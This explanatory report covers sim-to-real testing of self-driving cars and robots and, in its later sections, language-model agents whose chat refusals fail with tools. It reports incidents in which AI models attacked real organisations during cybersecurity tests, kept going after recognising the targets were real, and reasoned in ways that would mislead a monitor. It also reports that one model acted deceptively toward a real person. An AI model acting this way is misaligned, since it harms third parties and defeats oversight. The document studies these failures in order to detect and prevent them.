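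Results from real policies are rarely this clear, so each scene needs many runs. Suppose that a car stops in 99 of 100 runs for a yellow bus with its signals on, 40 for a white bus with its signals on, 55 for a yellow bus with its signals off and 5 for a white bus with its signals off. Removing the yellow paint lowers the stopping rate by 59 percentage points, while switching off the signals lowers it by 44. The car relies on both, but more on the colour. A test with only ordinary buses would have missed this because it would have shown 99 per cent compliance.

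Researchers have run similar tests on robots controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) gives the robot one task while showing it a camera view that accompanied a different task in training. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) finds that models built on different vision-language models differ substantially in how readily they learn visual shortcuts. Its training method, which discourages the model from using these shortcuts, often eliminated them in simulation and on real robots.

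The tester has to guess the cue before swapping it. Attribution maps, which mark the parts of an image that most influence a network's output, can suggest candidates but can also mislead. Langosco and colleagues made these maps for the CoinRun critic, the network that estimates future reward. The maps highlighted the wall at the end of the level at least as strongly as the coin, and the critic's estimates were highest beside the wall. But when the researchers let the character pass through the wall, it kept going right in all 114 cases. The policy, which chooses the character's moves, had learned to go right even though the critic had learned to value the wall, so a developer who looked only at the critic would have identified the wrong cue.

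The test also assumes that a policy treats a staged scene like a real one, which language-model agents may not do.

### Replaying each violation

A cue-swap test shows what a policy responds to, but a car can also pass a school bus because its camera missed the signals or its brakes responded late. *Attribution by replay* separates these causes by rerunning each violation in a simulator with one part of the system made perfect:

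1. Rebuild the encounter from the car's log and check that the violation happens again.
2. Rerun it with the true state of the signals supplied in place of the camera's estimate. If the violation disappears, attribute it to perception.
3. Rerun the remaining violations with the true state and perfect execution, so that the car does exactly what the policy requests. If a violation disappears now, attribute it to execution.
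4. Attribute the rest to the decision.

Suppose a fleet has committed 40 violations of the school-bus rule. If the policy is given the true signal state, 28 of them no longer occur, and if the car also carries out the policy's decisions perfectly, 7 more are eliminated. The remaining 5 are decision errors, in which the policy had the right information and a perfectly responsive car but still drove past the bus. More training on the rule could prevent at most those 5, while a better camera or detector might prevent up to 28.

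The order of the corrections can change the result. Some of the 28 violations may have involved both late detection and slow brakes, so that correcting either would have prevented them. If 3 of them were like this, and the other 7 needed only better brakes, correcting execution first would give 10 execution errors and 25 perception errors. Running the replay in both orders shows how many cases are ambiguous.

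The replay simulation has to be closed-loop, and repeated runs may not match. If one unmodified replay in ten fails to reproduce the violation, about 4 of the 40 violations would disappear even without the correction. Each replay therefore needs several runs with and without the correction. Some policies also turn images directly into steering and braking, with no separate signal estimate to replace. The tester could then make the signals in the images very clear, but this is a weaker correction because the network may still misread them.

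A shortcut can be in either perception or decision. Giving the policy the true signal state removes the error if the detector reports "signals on" for anything yellow, but not if the detector works and the policy responds to the colour instead of the detector's output. A cue-swap test on the detector alone can then confirm where the shortcut is.

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) investigated six unsafe runs in which a real car encountered a hesitating pedestrian dummy on a test track. They replayed the recorded data in a viewer that shows what the car's software detects, predicts and plans. They attributed one run to perception, one to a wrong prediction of the pedestrian's path, and four to planning, where the car wavered between yielding and overtaking. The perception failure led to a collision. They rightly call these causes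 hypotheses, because they did not rerun the car with the true state supplied to its software.

The simulator may also be at fault. In *RoboBuilder* (2026), AI agents design robots in simulation, and people build the successful designs by hand. When a real robot fails, the agent compares video of the robot with the simulation at matching moments and notes where they differ. It then attributes the failure to the design, the simulator or the build. A driving team could use the same comparison to check a replay before drawing conclusions from it.

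### Recognising the kind of shift

Replays can also indicate what has changed since training. Each kind of distribution shift should leave a different pattern, although real cases can involve more than one kind.

| What changed | When the true state is supplied | What would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance, such as snow on the signals | Most of the added violations disappear | They return when only the appearance changes |
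| How often each type of encounter occurs | The result depends on which type became more common | The violation rate within each type stays the same |
| How other road users behave | Most of the added violations remain | They disappear when the others behave as in training |
| The law | The added violations remain | They disappear when scored by the old law |

A car's violation rate can rise even if it behaves the same way in each situation, because the situations it handles badly can become more common. Suppose that a car breaks the rule at 1 per cent of ordinary school buses and 30 per cent of those with an unusual design. If the share of unusual buses rises from one in 100 to one in five, the overall violation rate rises from 1.29 to 6.8 per cent.

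Sometimes the policy depends on the frequency itself, in which case the rates within each type change too. Langosco and colleagues trained a policy in a game where keys open chests and only opened chests earn a reward. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the character still took detours to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless.

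The wrong prediction on the test track illustrates the effect of other people's behaviour. The software predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car, so the car moved forward. Giving the software the pedestrian's true position would not have corrected that prediction.

Errors follow the clearest pattern when the law changes. In Texas, drivers need not stop for a school bus on the far side of a physical barrier. Suppose another state requires drivers to stop for these buses too. A car that had learned the Texas rule perfectly would pass every such bus in the new state but make no additional errors in other situations. Better cameras would not help, and more training on Texas roads would only reinforce the old rule.

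### Searching for violations in simulation

These methods need violations to examine, and a good policy may commit very few in ordinary simulated driving. *Adaptive stress testing* searches for them. A second program controls the disturbances in the simulator, such as sensor errors and the movements of other vehicles, and learns by reinforcement learning to make the system fail in the most probable way. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) states the task as

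maximise P(s₀, a₀, …, sₜ, aₜ) subject to sₜ ∈ E

Here s stands for the states of the simulation, a for the disturbances, and E for the set of failures, such as passing a stopped bus. Suppose the car passes the bus if the camera misses the signals in three successive readings, and each miss has an independent probability of 0.1. The probability of this path is 0.001, so random testing would find it about once in 1,000 runs, while the search learns to select the misses that lead to the failure.

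*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) applied the method to a prototype system for preventing mid-air collisions between aircraft. It also describes a version that looks for failures in one system that do not occur in another, which could help check whether a software update has introduced new violations. Because detailed simulators are slow, *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer, 2021) first finds failures in a crude simulator and then adapts them to a detailed one. This took significantly fewer steps in the detailed simulator than searching there from the start. The method is still used, for example on ships in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026).

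The most probable failure is not always the most useful one. If there is a 0.01 probability that the bus's signals come on when the car is only ten metres away, the search will select that path over the three missed readings, although no policy could have stopped in time. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, report that the method tends to find such unavoidable failures and to keep finding the same types of failure. When they built knowledge of driving into the search, it found a wider range of failures.

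A search can find only failures that the simulator can represent. If the simulated buses have no stop arm, no search will reveal that the car mistakes a half-extended arm for a folded one. The estimated probability of a failure also depends on the simulator. In the example, the camera errors were independent, but on a real road low sun may blind the camera for several seconds. If the camera missed one reading, it would then almost certainly miss the next two, so the true probability of missing all three would be close to 0.1 instead of 0.001.

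Whether a simulator is good enough therefore depends on the kind of error being tested for. Engineers interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of several companies, said that a simulator adequate for testing a car's planning may be unsuitable for testing its perception. In the invented fleet, a simulator that supplied a clean signal state would have missed the 28 perception errors.

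### How many simulated failures recur

A simulator can raise false alarms by showing failures that do not happen in reality, or create false confidence by missing failures that do (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, 2026). *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) notes that researchers rarely measure whether a robot program that passes in simulation also works on the real robot. Two studies that repeated simulated tests on real machines give some idea of the size of both kinds of error.

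Fremont and colleagues ran 1,294 simulated tests in which a car turned right while a pedestrian crossed hesitantly. The rule required at least 2.5 metres between the centres of the car and the pedestrian, and the car violated it in 2 per cent of tests. They repeated two of the violations and five safe cases on a real track, several times each. The only unsafe run among the safe cases came from one they had already classed as marginal. The smallest distance in that case was 5.85 metres in simulation and 1.94 metres on the track.

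In *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search*, Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta (2026) tested a small rover that a neural network steered around a track. They searched for small patches of noise that changed the network's steering as much as possible on a set of representative camera images. They then ran the patches in a simulator to see whether the rover left the track. They also tried 60 of the patches on the real rover and compared each result with two simulated runs.

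| Real system | Simulated failures that recurred | Simulated passes that failed in reality |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 5 of 8 track runs | 1 of 15 track runs |
| Rover | 58 of 61 comparisons | 28 of 59 comparisons |

In both studies, most simulated failures also happened in reality, so they are usually worth investigating. Simulated passes were much less reliable for the rover, which failed almost half of those cases in reality. This may be partly because the real track had tighter turns than the simulated one, leaving the rover less room to recover. Sohail and colleagues chose the patterns deliberately, so the figures are not failure rates for ordinary driving. The car's better record comes from only five safe cases, on a track that the simulator had copied in detail.

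Some simulated failures are hard to test on a real machine. *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (2026) tested a simulated drone 11,160 times under unusual combinations of commands and conditions, and found 11 types of apparent failure. Three were mistakes in the program that judged the runs. The researchers selected six of the other eight for real flights. They left out one because it depended on GPS conditions they could not easily control outdoors, and the other because it might have crashed the drone.

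Running a test in several simulators can reduce false alarms. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) counts a failure as valid only if it occurs in all three simulators it uses. But this can discard real failures that only one simulator reproduces well, and it can't reveal failures that none of them reproduce. Mixed-reality tests, in which a real vehicle drives among virtual objects, use more of the real system. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compared them with pure simulation and with a real vehicle in a simulated environment, and only the mixed-reality tests reproduced the failures seen in real driving.

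## Software agents: from text to actions and from tests to real systems

Language-model agents also face conditions in deployment that their training did not include. Developers teach refusals mostly through written conversations. When a user asks for something harmful, training makes a reply such as "I can't help with that" more probable. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) point out in *Behavior Beyond Text* that most safety tests score written replies too. When the same model works as an agent, it also receives a list of tools and can answer with a *tool call*, which is structured text that names a tool and fills in its fields. Other software then carries out the call.

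Suppose an employee asks a model for a wire transfer that lacks the required approval. In chat, the model can refuse, and even a bad answer moves no money. If it has a transfer tool, the model might write "skip_approval" in the approval field and send the money. Moving from chat to tool use is a distribution shift in both what the model observes and what it can do, so a refusal learned in chat may not carry over.

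### Refusals in chat and in tool calls

Gupta and colleagues tested five open models with 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law, half of them harmful. Each request came as a plain chat message, a message to an agent with five tools, and a message to the same agent with added pressure to comply. A program checked the agents' tool calls for 20 forbidden actions, such as requesting protected patient data or leaving an authorisation field empty. It also flagged 1.4 to 3.4 per cent of the harmless agent runs, so false alarms explain little of the result.

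The main measure counts only requests that the model refused in chat:

divergence = requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe call with tools ÷ all requests refused in chat

If a model refuses 300 harmful requests in chat but makes an unsafe tool call for 60 of them when it has tools, its divergence is 20 per cent.

| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat (%) | Harmful requests that led to an unsafe call (%) | Divergence (%) | Divergence under pressure (%) |
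|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75.3 | 54.4 | 51.9 | 65.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 43.5 | 35.4 | 28.7 | 34.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76.0 | 28.9 | 22.9 | 22.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63.3 | 17.2 | 13.2 | 10.7 |
| Command R 7B | 66.7 | 11.2 | 9.8 | 9.8 |

A model's refusal rate in chat did not reliably predict its behaviour with tools. Qwen and Llama each refused about three quarters of the harmful requests, but Qwen's divergence was more than twice as high. Command R had the lowest divergence, partly because it made a tool call for only 11 per cent of harmful requests, though all of those calls were unsafe. Adding safety reminders to the agent's instructions helped some models a great deal (Gemma's divergence fell from 25 to 3 per cent) and others less (Qwen's fell from 63 to 39 per cent).

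Divergence leaves out the requests that a model answered in chat but did not act on with tools, so it does not measure a transfer gap. Mistral failed to refuse 56.5 per cent of harmful requests in chat and made unsafe tool calls for 35.4 per cent, so by a crude count it did better with tools. That comparison is doubtful, however, because a harmful answer and a forbidden call are different violations. The agent prompts also named specific tools, which the chat prompts did not, so some of the divergence may come from the wording rather than the tools.

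### A weaker refusal signal

To find out why refusals failed to carry over, Gupta and colleagues looked at the models' *activations*, the long lists of numbers that a model computes as it processes text. They averaged the activations for harmful requests and for harmless ones, and called the difference between the two averages a "refusal direction". If the averages were (5, 2) and (1, 2), they would differ only in the first number, so the direction would run along that number and a new request with activations (4, 7) would have a refusal score of 4.

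With tools, the average score for harmful requests fell in all five models except Llama. In every model, a low score predicted an unsafe call. A randomly chosen unsafe run had a lower score than a randomly chosen safe one between 76 and 86 per cent of the time.

If the low score caused the unsafe calls, restoring it should prevent them. Gupta and colleagues replaced the score in each agent run with its value from the matching chat prompt. This prevented only 13 per cent of unsafe calls in Llama, 20 per cent in Mistral, 24 per cent in Qwen and 34 per cent in Command R. It prevented 90 per cent in Gemma, but Gemma made only about 40 unsafe calls to begin with. In most of the prevented cases, the model made no call at all. Of the calls that remained, 80 to 96 per cent were still unsafe.

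One explanation is that refusal depends on more than this score, which is taken at only one layer and one point in the text. The score may also be a poor measure of refusal in some models. Removing the direction altogether made Qwen and Gemma refuse more in chat, when one would expect them to refuse less. Raising the score was no better as a remedy, because in Mistral and Llama the setting that eliminated nearly all unsafe calls also eliminated 87 to 90 per cent of the harmless ones.

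In *Tool Specifications Matter*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for the part of an agent's input that weakens the refusal signal. They kept each user request identical in the chat and agent settings, which makes their comparison cleaner. Llama-3.1-8B refused 58 per cent of harmful requests in chat and 3 per cent as an agent. The researchers then added the parts of the agent's input one at a time and measured how well a refusal score derived from chat separated harmful from harmless requests, where 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none.

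| Input | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 0.927 | 0.901 | 0.921 |
| Role description added | 0.933 | 0.894 | 0.916 |
| Instructions for using tools added | 0.891 | 0.863 | 0.885 |
| Tool specifications added | 0.740 | 0.786 | 0.815 |
| Same, with specifications in plain text | 0.885 | 0.845 | 0.898 |
| Same, with nonsense words in the original format | 0.776 | 0.770 | 0.827 |

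Tool specifications describe to the model what each tool does and what fields it has, usually in JSON, a notation of brackets and labels. Rewriting the specifications as plain text recovered between half and four fifths of the lost separation. Replacing their words with nonsense but keeping the notation made little difference, so the format seems to matter more than the content. Pan and colleagues suggest that models learn to associate this format with taking action because training on tool use pairs the two so often.

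They turned the finding into a runtime check called SafeKeep. The model first reads the request with the tools described in plain text and judges whether carrying it out would be unsafe. If so, the program blocks the tools and starts a refusal for the model to complete. Otherwise, the agent proceeds with the original tool specifications. Across four models, SafeKeep raised the average refusal rate for harmful requests from 23.8 to 70.6 per cent. It also lowered the success rate of *prompt injection* attacks, which hide instructions in data that a tool returns, from 25.6 to 2.5 per cent.

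Part of the gain comes from asking the model to judge the request at all, since the same check with specifications in the original format raised refusals to 45.0 per cent. The effect of plain text also varied widely between models. It raised refusals from 6 to 72 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B, but in GPT-5.4-mini refusals were lower with plain text (57 per cent) than with the original format (66 per cent). The format may therefore explain much of the problem in small open models and little of it in others.

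### Early and late in a session

Most safety tests present the harmful request at the start of a session. Sun, Liu and Weng (2026), in *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, gave seven open models 400 harmful requests in simulated settings such as a bank or an email account, either immediately or after up to 20 ordinary tasks, such as checking a balance. All seven were safer after 20 tasks than at the start, by 9 to 52 percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B avoided harmful actions in 5.7 per cent of cases at the start, 38.8 per cent after one task and 57.8 per cent after 20.

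This is surprising, because one might expect a history of doing what the user asks to make an agent more compliant with harmful requests too. Sun and colleagues suggest that ordinary tasks activate a more cautious "agent persona". To see which part of the history mattered, they kept the earlier requests but replaced the agent's work with a short phrase such as "Sure, I can help". On AgentHarm, a separate set of harmful tasks, this raised Llama-3.1-8B's safety rate from 35 to 91 per cent. But its score on ordinary tool tasks fell from 78 to 50 per cent, so some of that safety came from no longer using tools properly. When the agent had actually carried out the earlier tasks, its score on ordinary tasks rose from 79 to 87 per cent, so lost skill can't explain the main result.

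The position of a request in a session can create a transfer gap without any change in the model. Qwen3-4B took harmful actions in 55.9 per cent of cases at the start of a session and 27.5 per cent after 20 tasks. If developers tested it only in fresh sessions, and users made such requests only after 20 tasks, its transfer gap would be minus 28.4 percentage points. For deliberate misuse, the higher figure is more relevant because an attacker can usually open a new session.

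Sun and colleagues recommend having an agent complete five to ten ordinary tasks before users get access, and keeping that history in the session. Adding a safety instruction made agents safer at every point but did not remove the difference in safety between early and late requests. Even after 20 tasks, Llama-3.1-8B took harmful actions in about 42 per cent of cases, so a warm-up does not replace better training or a runtime check.

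### Training for capability and safety together

Training on refusals in agent tasks can address the shift directly, but it can also make an agent much less useful. Sun and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on 18,749 examples that mixed refusals of harmful tasks with harmless tool use. The model became much safer, but its score on multi-step tool tasks fell from 64 to 17 per cent because it largely stopped calling tools.

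Kang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, achieved a better balance with an agent that reads screenshots and operates a mouse and keyboard. They collected examples of 2,199 ordinary tasks, 460 tasks completed safely despite a hazard, and 81 refusals. They created the hazards by altering ordinary tasks, for instance by adding a deceptive pop-up or a fake website, while leaving a safe way to finish. A program checked every step because an agent could trigger a hazard and then undo the visible damage before the task ended.

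They trained Qwen3.5-9B on different combinations of these examples. The table shows its scores on two separate benchmarks, one for ordinary tasks and one for attacks.

| Training | Ordinary tasks completed (%) | Attacks avoided (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 41.8 | 5.0 |
| Ordinary tasks | 49.0 | 6.7 |
| Ordinary tasks and hazards | 53.2 | 13.0 |
| Ordinary tasks and refusals | 48.5 | 67.7 |
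| All three | 49.7 | 66.3 |
| All three, then rewards for completing ordinary tasks | 54.2 | 64.3 |

Getting better at ordinary tasks did not by itself make the agent much safer. The 81 refusals, 3 per cent of the examples, accounted for most of the improvement in safety. Kang and colleagues explain that training on completed tasks never shows an agent when to stop. The hazard examples seem to have preserved the agent's ability to do ordinary tasks. When the researchers replaced them with more refusals, the agent avoided about as many attacks but completed only 43.2 per cent of ordinary tasks.

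The safety learned from these examples also largely persisted after further training with rewards, which lowered attack avoidance by only 2 points. But Kang and colleagues acknowledge that "attacks avoided" includes cases where the agent refused, found a safe route or failed. The score therefore doesn't measure how often the agent safely did what the user wanted. It is also unclear why their training preserved skill when Sun and colleagues' training did not, since the two teams used different models, examples and tests.

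### The right intention in the wrong language

More refusal training would not help an agent that makes the right decision but fills in a field wrongly. GPT-5's extra errors on Chinese requests are mostly of this kind: it enters a value in the user's language when the field accepts only English. Liu and colleagues call this *parameter value language mismatch*.

Results for other languages support this explanation. The five models that Liu and colleagues list made errors on 4 to 14 per cent of English requests, 28.5 to 49.5 per cent of Chinese requests and 18 to 32 per cent of requests in Igbo, a Nigerian language. If the models mainly failed to understand the requests, one would expect the most errors in Igbo, because far less training text is available in Igbo than in Chinese. Igbo uses the Latin alphabet, which may make it easier for a model to produce values that the software accepts.

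Such an error can still break a rule, as when an agent searches a do-not-contact list for a name written in the wrong script. If the run were replayed with the name in the right script, the violation would not occur, which would show that the decision itself was sound. A simple check that rejects names in the wrong script would also prevent the violation.

### When a rule depends on what is real

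Some rules apply only if a situation is real. During a security exercise, an agent is allowed to break into a practice system but not a company's live one, so it has to tell them apart. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to recognise from its inputs whether it is in a test or in real use. It may show in the model's written reasoning, such as a remark that a scenario looks staged, or only in different behaviour.

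Evaluation awareness can make a test misleading in either direction. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 1 per cent of encounters it believes are tests and 10 per cent of those it believes are real. If it recognises 80 per cent of test encounters, its violation rate in the test is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.8 per cent. If it mistakes 5 per cent of real encounters for tests, its rate in the field is 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 10, or about 9.6 per cent. The transfer gap is almost 7 percentage points.

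Another agent might break the rule more often when it believes it is being tested, say in 40 per cent of those encounters and 2 per cent of the ones it believes are real. With the same rates of recognition, it would break the rule in 32.4 per cent of test encounters and 3.9 per cent of real ones. The test would overstate the average risk, but the agent would still be dangerous whenever it mistook a real system for a test.

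METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, called for deeper study of evaluation awareness when it reviewed Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. It said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for several weeks without major incidents.

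### Tests that reached real companies

In July 2026, Anthropic learned that its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations during cybersecurity tests. The models had mistaken the systems for parts of a test, or had attacked them despite recognising that they were real. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes a review of 141,006 test runs, which found such access by a Claude model in six runs, grouped into three incidents.

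In each test, the model had to retrieve secret information from a fictional target. The prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access but did not limit where the model could look. The internet was accessible because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the tests. The models had their usual safety training but ran without the classifiers and monitoring that protect Anthropic's released products.

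The three models made different decisions once there were signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in all four of its runs that it was attacking a real company's system. In two of them it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise. It continued the attack every time.
- Claude Mythos 5 noted early on that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet. It then decided that the environment was staged, partly because the systems showed the year 2026, and did not reconsider. It published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems.
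- An internal research model treated real computers as part of the exercise for most of its run and broke into one company's application. When it found that the system had no connection to the exercise, it concluded that the target was real and stopped.

Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the prompt had given the models false information. It also argued that a target's realistic appearance is weak evidence that it is real, since security tests often contain realistic details. Only the newest model stopped, which would fit with more advanced models responding better. But Anthropic warned that three isolated incidents were not a controlled comparison, and the models had faced different tasks and evidence.

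The violation rate among runs in which a model had the chance to attack a real target is probably far higher than 0.004 per cent (six runs in 141,006). The total includes every run in which a model could have obtained internet access, even if it never came across a real system. Calculating the rate per encounter would require the number of runs in which a model came across one.

### A less favourable second account

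Anthropic revised its view in September 2026 after a longer investigation. Its first search had missed a January incident in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked real targets. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case of similar severity. Anthropic also withdrew its earlier claims about what the models had believed, because it had relied too heavily on their written reasoning.

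The new evidence came mainly from *resampling*, in which the investigators restarted a model from a chosen point in its run, changed the information it saw and observed whether its actions changed. This works like a cue-swap test in which the cue is a sign that the situation is real.

Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often when the signs of reality were clearer, but its actions hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model that saw the same tool outputs without the preceding run were much more likely to interpret them as signs of a real system, which suggests that the run had biased the model's reading of the evidence. The internal model may have stopped by luck, because it continued the attack in most reruns. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when the investigators added clues that it had no permission.

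Anthropic now attributes the incidents to two faults in the models: biased reasoning, which favours whatever interpretation lets the task continue, and recklessness, a willingness to pursue the task even if doing so could cause harm. It still believes the incidents would not have occurred if the test environments had been isolated as intended. These explanations are compatible, because the open connection made the incidents possible, and the resampling shows that a false prompt alone does not explain how the models used it.

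Anthropic then recreated elements of the incidents in a simulation. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs, compared with about 30 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. The lower rate is encouraging, but it doesn't show how often they would wrongly state that a real system was simulated.

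Biased reasoning can also mislead a monitor that reads it. One of Anthropic's new monitoring systems would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led it to treat the targets as simulated. Monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behaviour in Anthropic's tests.

METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents independently. The initial agreement lasts eight weeks and gives METR access to transcripts and Anthropic's employees. An outside review is particularly valuable here because Anthropic's first account was too favourable to its own models.

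### The British institute's test

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a test from 25 to 28 July 2026 in which seven models made a total of 122 attempts at cybersecurity challenges. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the institute had deliberately given its agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safety filters. An open connection that nobody knew about therefore can't explain what happened.

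In 10 of the 122 runs, AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in a single run. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. The attempts failed and caused no known harm, according to AISI's technical paper, which the software developer Simon Willison quotes in a blog post (Willison, August 2026).

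About 8 per cent of runs had a violation, but this is an average over seven models, five of which committed none. The figure is also weak evidence about ordinary use, because the agents had been given a hacking task and ran without their normal filters. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reports that AISI urged "caution and nuance" in interpreting the incident. Even so, the institute called one sequence of actions by Mythos 5 the clearest example it had seen of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so.

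Developers can make such rules depend less on an agent's judgement of what is real. Anthropic thinks its models would probably not have gone onto the internet if the prompt had clearly listed the systems they were allowed to attack. A rule that permits attacks only on listed machines applies equally in a simulation and on the open internet. A runtime check can enforce it by blocking connections to every other address.

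## Measuring the gap before release

A team can run a policy past 10,000 stopped school buses overnight in a simulator, but it might manage only 200 runs with a borrowed bus on a closed road. The simulated violation rate is precise but may be wrong. A *matched test* corrects it using the real runs, which are more trustworthy but too few to give a precise rate on their own.

### Correcting the simulated rate

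The procedure has five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of the scenes the car will meet in use.
2. Stage each scene in reality and rebuild it in the simulator with the same positions, speeds and timing.
3. Run the same version of the policy, with the same runtime checks, through both versions of every scene, and count violations by the same definition.
4. Subtract the simulated result from the real one, scene by scene, and average the differences.
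5. Add this average to the violation rate in the large simulated sample.

Suppose the car breaks the rule in 1 per cent of 10,000 simulated runs. In 200 matched scenes, it breaks the rule ten times in reality (5 per cent) and three times in simulation (1.5 per cent). The corrected estimate is

1 + (5 − 1.5) = 4.5 per cent

and the estimated transfer gap is 3.5 percentage points.

The 200 scenes may happen to be harder than average, so the 5 per cent alone could be too high. Their simulated rate of 1.5 per cent, compared with 1 per cent overall, suggests that they are harder. Harder scenes tend to raise both the real and simulated rates, so the subtraction cancels part of the excess. Multiplying the overall simulated rate by 5/1.5 would give 3.3 per cent, but a ratio is unstable with so few violations. If the matched scenes had two simulated violations instead of three, both methods would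 give 5 per cent. With four, the ratio would give 2.5 per cent and the subtraction 4 per cent.

An interval for the estimate requires the results scene by scene. Suppose they are:

| | Violation in simulation | No violation in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Violation in reality | 2 | 8 |
| No violation in reality | 1 | 189 |

The difference is +1 in eight scenes, −1 in one scene and 0 in the other 191. These values have a variance, s², of about 0.044. With n matched scenes and a rate of p in N simulated runs, the standard error of the corrected estimate is

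√(s²/n + p(1 − p)/N) = √(0.00022 + 0.000001) ≈ 0.015

A 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about 1.6 to 7.4 per cent. Almost all of the uncertainty comes from the matched scenes, so even a million simulated runs would not noticeably narrow the interval. Narrowing it to one percentage point either way would take about 1,700 matched scenes.

The 200 real runs alone would give an interval from 2.0 to 8.0 per cent, so the simulator has helped very little. It helps more when the same scenes fail in both simulation and reality. If all three simulated violations had also occurred in reality, the interval would run from 1.9 to 7.1 per cent. If none had, it would run from 1.0 to 8.0 per cent, and the team would have got a narrower interval by using only the real runs.

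*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) applies this kind of correction to robots and gives two ways to improve the agreement between paired runs without any extra real runs. The first is to use the same random seed in both, so that a policy with a random element makes the same random choices. The second is to replace each simulated run with the average of 20 runs that start at slightly different points in a two-centimetre square around the real starting position. A single simulated run can succeed or fail by luck, because a gripper that starts a centimetre further left may miss its object.

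### What the interval assumes

The interval from 1.6 to 7.4 per cent is valid only if the matched scenes are a random sample of those the car will meet and the large simulated sample has the same mix of scenes. If the team deliberately chose difficult scenes, the correction would probably be too large.

The scenes also have to be independent. Ten runs at each of 20 bus stops contain less information than one run at each of 200, because a badly placed tree could affect all ten runs at one stop. The calculation uses a bell curve for the error, which is a rough approximation when only nine scenes gave different results.

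Matching a real scene to a simulated one can be difficult. *RobotArena ∞* (2025), which builds simulated scenes from videos of robots, reports that recreating the exact objects, textures and camera positions of those videos in reality is very hard. It therefore checked its simulator against real robots on only one task, putting a carrot on a plate. Two policies succeeded in both settings and one failed in both. This agreement is encouraging, but three policies on one task are too few to work out a useful correction for simulated results.

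A matched test also measures the gap for only one policy. A new version of the policy may exploit a different weakness of the simulator, so the team has to repeat the test. The bound behind SPiDR covers any policy but depends on an assumed mismatch between simulator and reality.

### Ranking policies and estimating rates

A developer choosing between two versions of a policy only needs a simulator that ranks them correctly. To decide whether the better version is safe enough to release, the developer also needs the simulator to estimate its violation rate accurately. A simulator can rank versions well but estimate violation rates badly, or the reverse.

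In 2020, Abhishek Kadian and colleagues proposed a sim-to-real correlation coefficient for robot navigation. It is the Pearson correlation between the scores of several policies in simulation, s, and in reality, t:

r = sum of (s − mean s)(t − mean t) ÷ √[sum of (s − mean s)² × sum of (t − mean t)²]

The correlation is 1 if the points lie exactly on a rising straight line and 0 if there is no linear relationship. It can be 1 even when the two scores differ. If four policies illegally pass 1, 2, 3 and 4 per cent of stopped buses in simulation, and 5, 10, 15 and 20 per cent in reality, the correlation is 1, although each simulated rate is only a fifth of the real one.

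A high correlation doesn't guarantee that policies are ranked correctly either, as *SimFoundry* (2026) points out. Suppose policy A completes 90 per cent of an easy task and 30 per cent of a hard one in simulation, while policy B completes 85 and 25 per cent. In reality the two policies' figures are swapped, so B is better at both tasks. The correlation across the four pairs is still 0.99, because both policies do much better on the easy task in both settings.

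*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) explains that Spearman correlation compares only ranks, so it ignores how far apart swapped policies are. Researchers therefore also report the *mean maximum rank violation*. For each policy, they find the others that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it, and take the largest real difference in performance between it and any of them. They then average these differences over all the policies. Suppose three policies have real violation rates of 2, 3 and 12 per cent. If the simulator swaps only the first two, the errors are 1, 1 and 0 percentage points, for an average of 0.67. If it instead ranks the worst policy first and leaves the other two in order, the errors are 10, 9 and 10 points, for an average of 9.67.

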